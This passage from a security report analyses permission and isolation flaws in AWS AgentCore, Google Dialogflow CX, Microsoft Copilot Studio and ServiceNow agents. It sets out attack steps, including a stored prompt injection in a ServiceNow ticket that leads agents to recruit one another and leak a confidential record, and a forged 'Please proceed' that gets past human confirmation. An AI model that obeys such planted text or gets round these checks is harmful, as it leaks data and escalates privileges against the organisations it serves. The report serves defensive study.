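so the interpreter may hold only permissions that all of its callers share. With the toolkit's wildcard, every agent in the account is a caller. If the support agent cannot read payroll files, finance's interpreter must not be able to read them either, and it can no longer do its job. If only the finance agent can invoke it, the condition becomes P ⊆ A for that one agent, and the interpreter can keep its access. The wildcard therefore makes it impossible to follow AWS's rule without crippling any interpreter that has a specialised task.

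Unit 42 inferred this attack from the policy, and Torkura later included it in the simulation. Torkura adds that the attacker gains nothing unless they find an interpreter with a more privileged role than the compromised agent's.

### Counting the excess for 20 agents

Suppose an account has 20 agents, and each has one memory store that no other agent needs. With the toolkit's roles, each agent can reach all 20 stores. That makes 20 × 20 = 400 agent-to-memory pairs, of which only 20 are necessary. The unneeded share is

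(400 − 20) / 400 = 95%.

With n agents, there are n² agent-store pairs and n of them are necessary, so the unneeded share is 1 − 1/n. It is 50% for two agents and 99% for a hundred. Adding a twenty-first agent creates 41 new pairs, and the new agent needs only the one for its own store. The other 40 let it access the 20 existing stores and let the 20 existing agents access its store.

The repair is short. AWS's list of AgentCore permissions shows that an action such as creating a memory event applies to a particular memory store, so a policy can name that store. Unit 42 gives the resource in the toolkit's policy as

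`arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:*:memory/*`

For an agent called "support", an administrator could replace it with

`arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:123456789012:memory/support_mem-7fQ2xLr9Ka`

which specifies the region, the account number and the store. The support agent now has one pair instead of 20. The account as a whole has 19 × 20 + 1 = 381 pairs, of which 361, or 94.8%, are still unneeded.

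The total barely changes because this edit protects the other agents' memories from the support agent, but the other 19 agents can still read the support agent's memory. If the customer rewrites the statement in all 20 roles, 20 pairs remain, all of them necessary. The toolkit could have produced the same result from the start by putting the store's name into each role it created.

By March 2026, AWS also allowed customers to attach a policy to the memory store itself. Classmethod's *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies* gives an example that denies several operations on one store to every identity except one role. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. A policy like this on the support agent's store, if it covered every memory operation, would shut out the other 19 agents even though their roles still had wildcards.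 The total would again be 381, but this time the support agent would benefit.

Reducing the memory count to 20 does not fully separate the agents. If the support agent can still invoke the finance agent, it can request the contents of the finance agent's memory. The other wildcards therefore need to be narrowed too. Torkura recommends limiting each agent to its own image repository and interpreter, and keeping memory identifiers out of images. Torkura also advises customers to separate agents by sensitivity, so that a less trusted agent cannot invoke a more trusted one.

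For calls between agents, AWS suggests putting a gateway in front of the runtime to control who may call which agent. The customer must also set the runtime to reject calls that do not come through the gateway. Otherwise, an agent with a wildcard permission could call the runtime directly and bypass the gateway's rules.

### AWS's response

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS accepted the main point in its statement, writing that the roles have a "flat permission structure" that does not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing.

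AWS agrees with Unit 42 and Torkura about what the permissions were, so the finding does not depend only on the two security vendors. The likelihood of an attack is less clear, because both vendors start with an agent that the attacker already controls and neither describes an attack on an actual customer.

Another flaw in the toolkit could have let an outsider insert code that AgentCore would then run. According to *aws/bedrock-agentcore-starter-toolkit* on the release tracker releasealert.dev, versions before 0.1.13 did not verify the ownership of a storage bucket used in building agents. Inside an agent with the default role, the inserted code would have had all of that role's wildcard permissions.

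AWS fixed the bucket flaw in the software but told Unit 42 that customers should write their own roles. Metula (2026), a security consultant at AppSec Labs, found this response inadequate and mocked the idea that the new warning would deter attackers. The criticism is partly fair, because a warning can prompt a careful customer to replace the role but doesn't protect an agent whose owner never reads it.

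### Are easy defaults worth the risk?

Creating roles automatically is reasonable because many people who install a starter toolkit are new to the platform and do not yet know which permissions their agent will need. If they had to write a policy first, some would give up, and others would copy an even broader one from the internet. The April 2026 edition of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* defends broad access as a way to make rapid prototyping easier. In a test account that holds no real data, the wildcards expose very little. A developer who wants a narrower role can name one when configuring the agent.

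The danger is that the test role goes into production with the agent. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* claims that most Bedrock agents in production still run on the role they were built with, but gives no figures for agents. It cites Sonrai's research that people and software leave over 90% of their cloud permissions unused. That figure covers cloud identities in general, and Sonrai sells a product for removing unused permissions.

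The process it describes is plausible, though. A developer gets an "access denied" error, attaches a broad policy to get past it and never removes it. Such mistakes last because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people complain only when they are locked out. The toolkit's role works as well in production as it did in testing, so nothing prompts the developer to reconsider it.

Much of this disagreement disappears because the toolkit can create roles automatically without using wildcards. It creates the agent's repository and memory store, so it could write their names into the role, and the developer would still get a working agent with one command. The default role could also omit permission to invoke other agents, since a first agent has none to invoke.

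AWS's own tools already come close to this. In the toolkit's guide, the role for the service that builds the agent's image can push to only one named repository. The guide's section on production includes a policy that limits the agent to its own repository. An AWS library for defining cloud resources in code also appears to grant access by default only to the image repository the developer has chosen, although the wording is loose.

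It is much harder to guess which customer database an agent will need, but the toolkit's wildcards did not cover those databases, so developers still had to add that access themselves. Convenience is therefore a reason to create roles automatically, but not to include the wildcards that Unit 42 found.

Customers can repair an existing role in two main ways. They can start with no permissions and add only what each task requires, as AWS recommends, or they can use AWS's IAM Access Analyzer to generate a policy from the actions recorded in CloudTrail. Sonrai Security points out that if those records include the testing period, the policy will reflect how the developers built the agent instead of what it does in production. The policy may also lack permissions the agent needs, because CloudTrail omits memory reads and interpreter sessions by default, and because the agent's job may include actions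 the model has not yet chosen. The generated policy is therefore a useful first draft, but someone who understands the agent's job has to correct it.

### Changes since the report

AWS has replaced the starter toolkit with another command-line program, the AgentCore CLI, which it now recommends to new customers. AWS's *A starter toolkit for using Bedrock AgentCore* describes the toolkit as still available for existing projects but "no longer the recommended starting point".

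It is less clear whether the toolkit still creates the same roles. In June 2026, Torkura wrote that it did, but the simulation attached the wildcard role to its own agent, so it does not prove what the latest version would generate. The toolkit's guide from the same month includes an execution policy that has the wildcard for images but grants no access to memories, interpreters or other agents. The toolkit may have changed, or the guide may be incomplete. Customers can check the role in their own account.

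According to AWS's March 2026 guide *IAM Permissions*, the CLI instead passes each deployment to CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. By default, CloudFormation uses a role with full administrator access. Neither the agent nor the developer can use this role directly, so the code that reads strangers' messages does not have the broadest permissions. The guide also describes a permission boundary, which limits what an agent's role can do, but the CLI could not yet apply one.

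By April 2026, AWS had also applied the "development and testing" warning to the CLI's policies, and in June it told customers in its security guide not to use them in production. The current edition of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* still reserves broad deployment permissions for development and testing. It adds that the permissions a deployment needs depend on what the project contains, so no single least-privilege policy fits every project.

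The same page provides a sample execution role for customers who write their own. An agent with this role cannot read other agents' memories, use their interpreters or invoke them, so the attack that Unit 42 described would fail at its last step. But the sample allows the agent to download every container image in the account's region. A customer who copies it leaves other agents' source code exposed, along with any passwords stored in the images. A second sample, for agents that customers upload as plain code, has no image permissions.

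The sample role for containers also lets the agent request a workload access token for a user by supplying any name, with no check by an identity provider. Elsewhere on the page, AWS tells customers whose applications have signed user tokens to deny this permission in production.

Existing customers may keep their old roles even after they switch tools. The CLI's import command for toolkit projects originally ignored the old role and created a new one. A change accepted into AWS's public code repository on 30 March 2026 makes the command copy the old role into the new project instead (jesseturner21, 2026, *feat(import): extract and pass through executionRoleArn from starter toolkit YAML*).

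Keeping the existing role is sensible because a live agent may depend on permissions that its owner added over time, and a new role could break it. A customer who had carefully written a narrow role would also want to keep it. But the command also preserves a wildcard role that the toolkit created for testing. AWS's *Migrating from the Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit to the AgentCore CLI* confirms that the CLI will not manage or modify the imported role. To replace it, the customer has to delete the role's entry from the project's configuration file and redeploy the agent.

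## Google Dialogflow CX and the runtime its agents shared

AWS could have fixed its toolkit's roles by replacing the wildcards with the names of each agent's own resources. Customers of Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chat and voice bots, could already limit permissions to individual agents, but this did not keep the agents isolated from one another. *Rogue Agent*, a July 2026 study by the data-security company Varonis, showed that someone with permission to edit one agent could take over others in the same Google Cloud project, because the agents' code ran in the same runtime.

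### Playbooks and Code Blocks

Companies use Dialogflow CX for customer support, banking and healthcare, so the conversations often contain personal and payment details. Developers build its agents largely from playbooks. According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, each one covers a particular task and has a name, a goal, written instructions, sample conversations and parameters that store information from the conversation. At every turn, Dialogflow combines the playbook's text and the conversation so far into a prompt for the model.

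Written instructions give a developer only loose control over a model. In April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*, Google added Code Blocks, which let developers put Python code in a playbook. One example in Google Cloud's *Code blocks* is a function that checks whether a number is prime. The model can call the function but does not see its code. Other functions run automatically, for instance before the model chooses each action. A Code Block can also call the built-in function `respond`, which sends the user a fixed reply instead of one written by the model.

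Anyone who can edit a playbook can therefore run code. As The Hacker News pointed out, the permission this requires, `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, looks like it only allows editing content.

Google lets customers restrict such permissions to a single agent. According to Google Cloud's *Access control*, an administrator can attach a condition to a role so that the role applies only to resources whose names begin with that agent's path. A company could use this to let a contractor edit its opening-hours bot but not its payments bot.

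### One file beneath every agent

Google ran the Code Blocks on Cloud Run, its container service. Within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks shared one environment, which Google managed and the customer could not inspect. Varonis found that this environment had a writable file system and open access to the internet. The code ran under a user account that could change system files, and nothing restricted what the Python code could do.

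Each time an agent used a Code Block, Dialogflow appended the customer's code to Google's internal code and passed the combined text to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program. Google's code defined functions such as `respond` and variables that held the full conversation history and session details. A single file in the shared environment managed this process for every agent, and any Code Block could overwrite that file.

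The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker adds a Code Block to the one agent they have permission to edit.
2. When the block runs, it downloads an altered version of the shared file from a storage bucket the attacker controls and overwrites the original.
3. From then on, the altered file handles every Code Block that any agent in the project runs, and has access to that agent's conversation.
4. The attacker restores the first agent's original Code Block. The Dialogflow console looks normal again, but the altered file is still in the environment.

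In the first step, Google's permission system, IAM, correctly confirmed that the user could update this particular agent. But IAM did not control whether the file could be overwritten. The container's operating system did, and it grants access by user account. Since the agents' code ran under one account, the operating system gave all of it the same access.

Let E be the set of agents that a user has permission to edit, and C the set of agents in the project that use Code Blocks. An administrator who looked at the permissions would conclude that the user controlled E. In the shared environment, anyone who could edit even one playbook could control

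E ∪ C,

the agents in either set. Narrowing E to a single agent did nothing to C. If the payments bot used Code Blocks, the contractor who maintained the opening-hours bot could take it over.

This also made the best-protected agent about as vulnerable as the worst-protected one. Suppose a project has 30 agents with Code Blocks, each with its own editor, and each editor independently has a 1% chance of losing their password to an attacker in a given year. If the agents ran separately, the payments bot would face a 1% risk from stolen passwords. In a shared environment, any of the 30 passwords would do, so the risk is

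1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Even if the company made the payments editor's account impossible to steal, the other 29 would still leave a risk of about 25%.

The design violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism because all the agents depended on a shared file that any agent's code could rewrite.

### Reading and answering other bots' conversations

The altered file could copy conversations to the attacker's server as they happened. It could also call `respond` to send users any message the attacker chose. Varonis gives the example of a request to log in again. The request would appear in the company's real chat window, apparently from the same bot, and any password the customer typed would reach the attacker in the next copy of the conversation.

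The company would have had trouble noticing the attack. Google's Cloud Logging recorded neither the overwriting of the file nor the code the attacker put in it, so the company's logs would not have shown that anyone was reading conversations or changing replies. Varonis calls the attack "virtually undetectable", which slightly overstates it, because the attacker had to update a playbook to start the attack and again to hide it, and those updates could appear in Dialogflow's audit logs. An investigator might see that a developer's account had changed a playbook twice in one night from an unfamiliar address, but not what the Code Block had contained between those changes. If the malicious code had crashed, error messages from failed requests might give another clue.

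Varonis calls the malicious code persistent but does not report how long it survived, so it is unclear how long a takeover would have lasted. Cloud Run normally discards a container's files when it shuts down, and it can start more containers when traffic is heavy. The attacker might therefore have had to repeat the second step, which would have left more playbook updates in the logs.

### Outside the customer's perimeter

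Some customers had guarded against data leaks by setting up VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that puts a perimeter around chosen services and data. According to Google Cloud's *Using VPC Service Controls*, a perimeter around Dialogflow keeps agent data, users' messages and the bot's replies from leaving. With the perimeter in place, Dialogflow also blocks most webhooks, which are calls an agent makes to an outside web address during a conversation. The perimeter is supposed to stop even someone with valid credentials from taking data out.

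But the perimeter surrounded the customer's project, and Code Blocks ran outside it in Google's Cloud Run environment. Conversations had to enter that environment for Code Blocks to work, and the code could then send them anywhere. Varonis tested this with an agent inside a perimeter. A short Code Block used a web library included with Python to contact the researchers' server, which could also send commands back. This would have given an attacker continuing remote control.

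According to Google's documentation, Code Blocks cannot make remote calls directly or contain objects that persist data. The environment Varonis tested enforced neither limit. A careful customer who relied on the documentation and the perimeter could reasonably have thought this route was closed.

Sending data out this way did not require overwriting the shared file. The perimeter flaw therefore mattered even in a project with only one agent, where an employee with permission to edit the agent could have exported its conversations. Separate environments for each agent would not have fixed this unless Google also restricted their internet access.

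The code could also reach the environment's metadata service, as Unit 42's tool could on Agent Engine, and obtain a token for a Google-managed account. This account had few privileges, so the token was much less useful than the one Unit 42 obtained. Varonis was concerned that the token would become more dangerous if Google ever gave the account more permissions.

### Limits of the finding and Google's fixes

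The attack required permission to update a playbook, so an outsider who could only chat with a bot could not have carried it out. The realistic attackers were a malicious employee and someone who had taken over a developer's account. Only agents with Code Blocks were exposed to the takeover. The attack crossed the boundary between agents in one project. Varonis tested only in its own Google Cloud environment and did not reach another customer's agents. The flaw would have been far more serious if customers had shared a runtime.

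Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully fixed the flaw in June. Varonis knew of no exploitation before the fix. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, a Google Cloud spokesperson said that the company knew of no compromised customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

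According to Varonis, however, both companies recommend that customers check their past playbook updates. Google has fixed the service, but someone may have used the flaw before the fix. The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than usual that no one did, because an attack would have left few traces.

Google responded differently to XM Cyber, describing the access that agents' shared account gave on Agent Engine as "working as intended". The responses may have differed because Google had documented that account's permissions, whereas the Dialogflow runtime contradicted a restriction that Google offered to customers.

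Varonis reports that Google fixed every affected component, but does not say whether agents now run separately. Making the shared file read-only would stop the attack Varonis performed, but Python code can also replace functions in a running program's memory without changing any file. If one long-running process still handled several agents' Code Blocks, a malicious block might be able to interfere with the others that way. Running agents in separate processes under separate accounts would be safer, and running them on separate machines would be safer still.

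### A shared identity behind the tools

Separate runtimes would not have fully isolated Dialogflow's agents, because their tools could act under a shared identity. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (October 2025) describes how certain tools ran as the Dialogflow service agent, an account with broad permissions across Google Cloud services.

Liv Matan of the security company Tenable started with a ready-made agent that answers questions about films, using a BigQuery tool to look up data. Matan set the tool to authenticate with the service agent's ID token and replaced the tool's web address with another. When a chat with the agent triggered the tool, Dialogflow called the new address with the service agent's authority.

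With only permission to update a tool, the attacker could run programs on Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, a similar Google service for small pieces of code, without permission to invoke either. Dialogflow was a confused deputy, and again, permission to change one agent's settings gave access to resources outside that agent.

The severity is hard to judge from Tenable's advisory, because its summary calls the flaw critical but its risk rating is "Low". Google rated the report S1 for severity and paid a bounty, then sent Tenable a clarification of the impact based on Google's own tests. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 11 October 2025, four months after Tenable reported it.

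Google had already fixed a similar flaw in February 2025. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, 2025), a developer who could edit an agent's webhooks could make them use the service agent's access token and so go from agent-level to project-level privileges. In June, Google discontinued these access tokens for webhooks and tools, two days after Tenable reported that the service agent's ID token could be abused.

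On the day Tenable published its advisory, Google announced that customers could choose a service account for each tool or webhook. According to Google Cloud's *Playbook tools*, choosing one requires the Service Account User role, as on Agent Engine, so someone who can edit a tool can no longer use the account's permissions without that role. But the same guide still lists the service agent's ID token as an option, and that token can call Cloud Run services in the agent's own project without further permission.

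A more serious flaw followed in the feature for importing playbooks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.4 out of 10. Dialogflow failed to check users' authorisation, so a user with certain roles could import a specially written playbook and potentially take over the whole project. Google patched this in March 2026, while still working on the flaw Varonis had found.

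### Permissions need a boundary underneath

Limiting a permission to one agent protects the others only if that agent's code cannot change the runtime they share. The contractor needed access to the opening-hours bot to update its playbook, so a stricter review of the permissions would not have found anything to remove. The excess powers came from the runtime, which let the contractor's code write to system files and contact any server. These powers did not appear in any role the customer could see.

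Google has put tighter limits on customer code in CX Agent Studio, a newer product for building such bots. According to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls for CX Agent Studio*, tools and callbacks (functions that run at set points in a conversation) cannot send requests to arbitrary web addresses when a perimeter is on. Google Cloud also calls the Python environment a "secure sandbox environment" and restricts which modules the code may import. These measures address the route that Varonis used to get data past the perimeter. They do not by themselves show that two agents' code runs in separate environments, which a platform achieves by giving each session its own isolated runtime.

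Customers cannot rebuild a runtime that Google manages, but they can choose which agents share a project. Dialogflow's agents shared their Code Block environment only within a project, so a payments bot in its own project would have been safe from an attacker who could edit only the opening-hours bot. Separate projects add administrative work, and sharing data between the bots requires cross-project access. For agents that handle passwords or payments, a separate project would still have been safer than the per-agent condition, which left them exposed to everyone who could edit a playbook in the same project.

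## Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow agents that act with another person's authority

In the Google and Amazon cases, attackers gained the permissions of accounts created for software. Agents on business platforms often use a person's account instead, so what they can do depends on that person's permissions. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, the builder of an agent can let it use their own permissions for everyone who chats with it. ServiceNow's agents normally use the permissions of the person chatting, which is safer but did not stop a user with very few permissions from getting an administrator's agents to work for them.

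### Maker credentials and user credentials

Copilot Studio lets office workers build agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls the builder the maker. Many of an agent's tools are connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as SharePoint and Slack. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* puts their number at more than a thousand. A connector usually has to sign in to its service as someone, and Microsoft gives the maker two options for whose account it uses.

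With end-user credentials, the agent asks the person chatting to sign in to the service, unless they already have. The service then applies that person's permissions, so the agent can't open a file that the person can't open.

With maker-provided credentials, the maker signs in while building the agent, and the agent reuses that connection for every user. The connected service therefore checks the maker's permissions, not the user's. This makes the agent a confused deputy, because it uses the maker's authority on behalf of anyone who can chat with it.

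Suppose an administrator in human resources builds an agent that tells employees how much leave they have left. The staff database holds 2,000 records, each with a salary, a home address and a leave balance, and the administrator is allowed to read all of them. They connect the agent to the database with their own credentials, test it with a question about their own leave, get the right answer and share the agent with the whole company.

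A new employee, who is allowed to read only their own record, asks the agent how much leave they have. The agent queries the database through the administrator's connection, the database checks that the administrator can read the record, and the employee gets the answer. If the employee then asks what the finance director earns, the database allows that query too, because it also uses the administrator's account. The administrator may have instructed the agent to discuss only the user's own leave, but a persistent user may persuade the model to ignore that instruction.

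Let T be everything the tool is able to do, M the maker's permissions and U the user's. With maker credentials the agent can reach T ∩ M, and with end-user credentials it can reach T ∩ U. What the user gains from the maker's credentials is therefore

(T ∩ M) \ U.

For the new employee, the gain is 6,000 − 3 = 5,997 items. A tool that could return only leave balances would reduce the gain to 1,999 items, none of them a salary. If the original tool could also edit records, the employee might raise their own pay, and the database's log would probably attribute the change to the administrator.

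Maker credentials have legitimate uses. Microsoft recommends them for low-risk tools, such as one that fetches a weather forecast or finds the support team's phone number for a postal code, and recommends user authentication when access to data must be restricted. But makers also choose them because they solve a practical problem. Duffy (2026), who asked for help on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wanted colleagues to get ServiceNow data through an agent and thought Duffy's own read-only access was enough. A coworker found the fix, which was to switch the tool to maker-provided credentials. Read-only access limits the damage, but colleagues could now see whatever the tool could read in ServiceNow under Duffy's account.

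### Microsoft's list of common misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft listed maker authentication sixth among ten agent misconfigurations it sees in real organisations. According to Microsoft, maker authentication bypasses least privilege and weakens separation of duties, the practice of dividing sensitive work so that no one person can do all of it.

The other nine are:

- sharing an agent with the whole organisation or with very broad groups
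- letting people use it without signing in
- having it make raw web requests that bypass the managed connectors
- letting it send email to addresses that the model chooses or that lie outside the company
- leaving unused agents and connections in place
- writing passwords or keys into the agent's definition
- connecting tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software, without reviewing them
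- letting the model plan its own actions without any instructions
- keeping agents whose owners have left

Several of these problems are much worse in combination. Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent whose maker, a member of the support team, connects it to a company database and doesn't require users to sign in because the agent is meant only for internal use. That simple agent has more than half of the ten problems. If its database connection uses the maker's credentials, anyone who finds the link can query the database as the maker. If it used end-user credentials, a stranger's query would fail because they would have no account to sign in with.

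Accounts differ on which credentials a tool uses by default. Microsoft states in the same article that tools use end-user credentials by default and that makers may leave author authentication on because it is the default for "certain tools". BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often preselects the maker's credentials. One of its researchers, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, calls them the default without qualification in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. Duffy, however, had to change the setting to use the maker's credentials. The default probably varies by tool, so a maker cannot safely assume either kind of credentials.

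There appears to be no published figure for how many Copilot Studio agents run on maker credentials. Microsoft gives no counts for any of the ten problems it describes. Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that agents "typically" act with the maker's access and that least privilege is the exception, but gave no sample or percentage. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. Microsoft does report that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, which gives some idea of how many organisations could have the problem but doesn't measure how many do. Companies can count their own cases with a ready-made Microsoft search that lists published agents with author authentication.

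### Blocking maker credentials

Copilot Studio warns makers when they switch a tool to their own credentials. The warning is weak protection because a maker like Duffy is changing the setting on purpose.

Administrators can also forbid maker credentials. According to a Microsoft notice on itelio's website, this control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. It applies to a whole environment, Microsoft's term for a container of agents, apps and data with common rules. Microsoft says that turning it on switches every tool of every agent in the environment to end-user credentials at once. In the example, the new employee would have to sign in to the staff database and could read only their own record.

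The control makes tools fail in agents that run at night or start when an email arrives, because nobody is present to sign in. A company that depends on such agents has to exempt their environment from it or find them another identity. This may be why Microsoft left the control off by default, although it could have turned it on for new environments without breaking anything that already worked.

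A less restrictive measure went into preview in July 2026, according to another notice that itelio reposted. It prevents makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials not intended for reuse. Sharing is the dangerous step, because an agent that uses its maker's permissions gives nobody extra access as long as only the maker can talk to it.

### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

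ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support, where most requests arrive as tickets. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that read, sort and update those tickets. By default, these agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, much like a Copilot Studio agent with end-user credentials.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a way around this, published in November 2025. It depended on agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task find another one that can. Discovery requires three conditions, all of which were met by default. The language model has to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel. Each agent also has to be marked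 as discoverable, which ServiceNow did when a customer published it.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets. The other, called Record Management, could read, create and update records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and attacked as follows:

1. The user filed a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket, which this user had no permission to open, into the new one. If the agent could not do this alone, it was to look for other agents that could.
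2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. The agent read the description, followed it and recruited the Record Management agent.
4. That agent copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni calls the attack a second-order prompt injection because the hostile text sits in a stored record until someone with more authority sends an agent to read it. In other tests, more elaborate prompts got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role, and to email data out where the system allowed that.

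The agents ran with the user's permissions, but this did not prevent the attack because the user was the administrator. The attacker needed no access to the agents. The weak agent's own tools were harmless, but with discovery on, a hijacked agent could use any of its team's tools, within the permissions of whoever had started the conversation.

Costello demonstrated this in a test system and describes no attack on a real customer. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November, the same month, it announced AgentGuard, a product for blocking such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make it clearer. Costello agreed that it was intended and found it alarming for that reason, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration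 options".

### Should discovery be opt-in?

ServiceNow's answer resembles Google's "working as intended". Clearer documentation helps little here because, according to AppOmni, most administrators do not know that the components behind discovery exist, so few customers can have weighed the risk and accepted it.

The number of possible pairings also grows quickly with team size. In a team of ten agents, each can recruit nine others, which gives 90 pairings. If the company divides them into five teams of two, only 10 remain. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would require an administrator to approve each pairing before allowing it, and the administrator would probably approve only a handful.

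The case against turning discovery off by default is that the feature is useful mainly because customers can combine agents without designing a workflow for every task. Many customers would also turn it on for every agent they have. A compromise would be to leave it on for agents that only read and require approval for agents that can change records or send email. That would have stopped the attack on the ticket, because the categorising agent could not have found the Record Management agent that did the copying.

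AppOmni advises customers to give each team only the agents that one kind of task requires, and to put powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person must confirm each action. It does not ask for a different default. Under supervision, the administrator in the ticket attack would have seen a request to copy one ticket's text into another and might have refused. But supervised mode works only if the right person confirms the action, and another flaw in ServiceNow let an attacker do the confirming.

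### The shared secret behind BodySnatcher

In January 2026, AppOmni published a second finding by Costello, a vulnerability it named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). An attacker with no account could impersonate any ServiceNow user by supplying that user's email address. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

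The flaw was in an interface that lets outside programs, such as a chatbot in Slack, send messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. For each message, the outside program must first present a secret, which works as its password. ServiceNow must then identify which of its users sent it, which it can do by automatically linking the outside person to a ServiceNow account.

Both checks failed for the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow shipped the same secret, a readable phrase instead of a random string, to every customer and never changed it. Anyone who learned it at one company could use it at all the others where those connections were active. The second check required only an email address, with no password or multi-factor authentication (further proof such as a code from the user's phone), so it didn't verify that the person entering the address was its owner.

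By themselves, these mistakes were of limited use. An attacker could send a message to the company's support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking for a new account, but could not see the reply. Agents made the flaw far more dangerous. Costello found an internal chatbot workflow that would start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even one that the customer had never deployed to a channel. The full attack went like this:

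1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow treats the attacker as that administrator.
2. The message starts the Record Management agent and tells it to create a new user with the administrator role.
3. The agent's record-creating tool is in supervised mode, so the agent asks for confirmation. Its request goes to an address the attacker cannot read. The attacker simply waits eight to ten seconds and sends "Please proceed", then does the same when the agent asks about the role.
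4. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logs in.

The Record Management agent and the administrator role both came with the product, and each had the same identifier at every customer, so the attacker did not have to study the target first.

Human confirmation did not stop the attack because ServiceNow asked the impostor to confirm. Two measures unrelated to AI would have helped. Requiring multi-factor authentication to link accounts would have stopped the attack at its first step, even if the attacker knew the secret. Giving each customer a different secret would have forced the attacker to steal one from each target.

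Least privilege would have limited the damage later in the attack. AppOmni's November article described the Record Management agent as handling task records, but the agent's creation tool could add a record to any table, including the one that assigns roles. An example agent that ServiceNow installed for every customer did not need to create administrators. The vulnerability database GCVE classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", although the failure to verify the user came first.

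ServiceNow responded to this flaw much faster than to the agent discovery issue, where it saw nothing to fix. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts, replaced the secret and removed the Record Management agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) mentions no known exploitation.

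Customers can still recreate the problem with their own agents and connections. AppOmni advises them to review new agents before deployment and to switch off unused ones, since an agent only had to be active for the attack to work. It also warns that choosing multi-factor authentication in a connection's settings is not enough, because the script that links the accounts has to do the check.

### The user's permissions or the agent's own

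Maker credentials are a poor choice for private data, which leaves two serious options. The agent can act with the current user's permissions, which is called delegated access, or it can have its own identity and permissions. In the leave example, the agent's own identity might have access only to leave balances. The table shows how many of the 6,000 items in the staff database the agent could then read. It needs only one to answer a question about somebody's leave.

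| Whose permissions the agent uses | When the new employee asks | When the administrator asks |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The current user's | 3 | 6,000 |
| Its own, for leave balances only | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Delegated access protects the database when the user is a new employee, but much less when the user is an administrator. The agent then inherits access to every salary and address, even if it only needs to look up one leave balance. If it reads a hostile note in a leave request, the attacker can try to reach all 6,000 items, as the ticket's author did at ServiceNow. Most organisations also give people more access than they need, and delegated access passes the excess on to the agent. Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents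 should not inherit all their users' permissions, because they find routes to a goal that no person would have tried.

Giving the agent a separate identity stops any user from getting salaries through it. But the new employee can still look up 1,999 colleagues' leave, because the database no longer receives the user's identity. This is the same confusion that maker credentials cause, with less at stake. A platform can avoid it by requiring both the user and the agent to have permission.

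The two arrangements also leave different records. When a Copilot Studio connector acts for a user, as most do, Microsoft's audit logs list the action under the user's name and note that an agent was involved. When the agent has a separate identity, the log may show only that the agent opened a file. Scott points out that such an entry doesn't show who authorised the access or why. The platform can fix this by recording the requester alongside the agent, but someone has to build that in, which is harder when one agent hands a task to another.

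New Copilot Studio agents automatically get an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory service, but their connectors can still sign in as the user or the agent's maker. An agent's identity therefore does not determine which permissions its tools use. Heil (2026) warns administrators in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* that an agent identity, an agent acting for a user and an agent with its own user account need different controls.

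Some agents have no user to act for. An agent that checks invoices every night needs either its own account or somebody else's, and for a long time the easy choice was its maker's. In October 2026, Microsoft announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, describes them as one of several features for agents that belong to the organisation and stay in use after any one employee leaves a job. A company could give the invoice checker such an account and then forbid maker credentials without breaking the agent.

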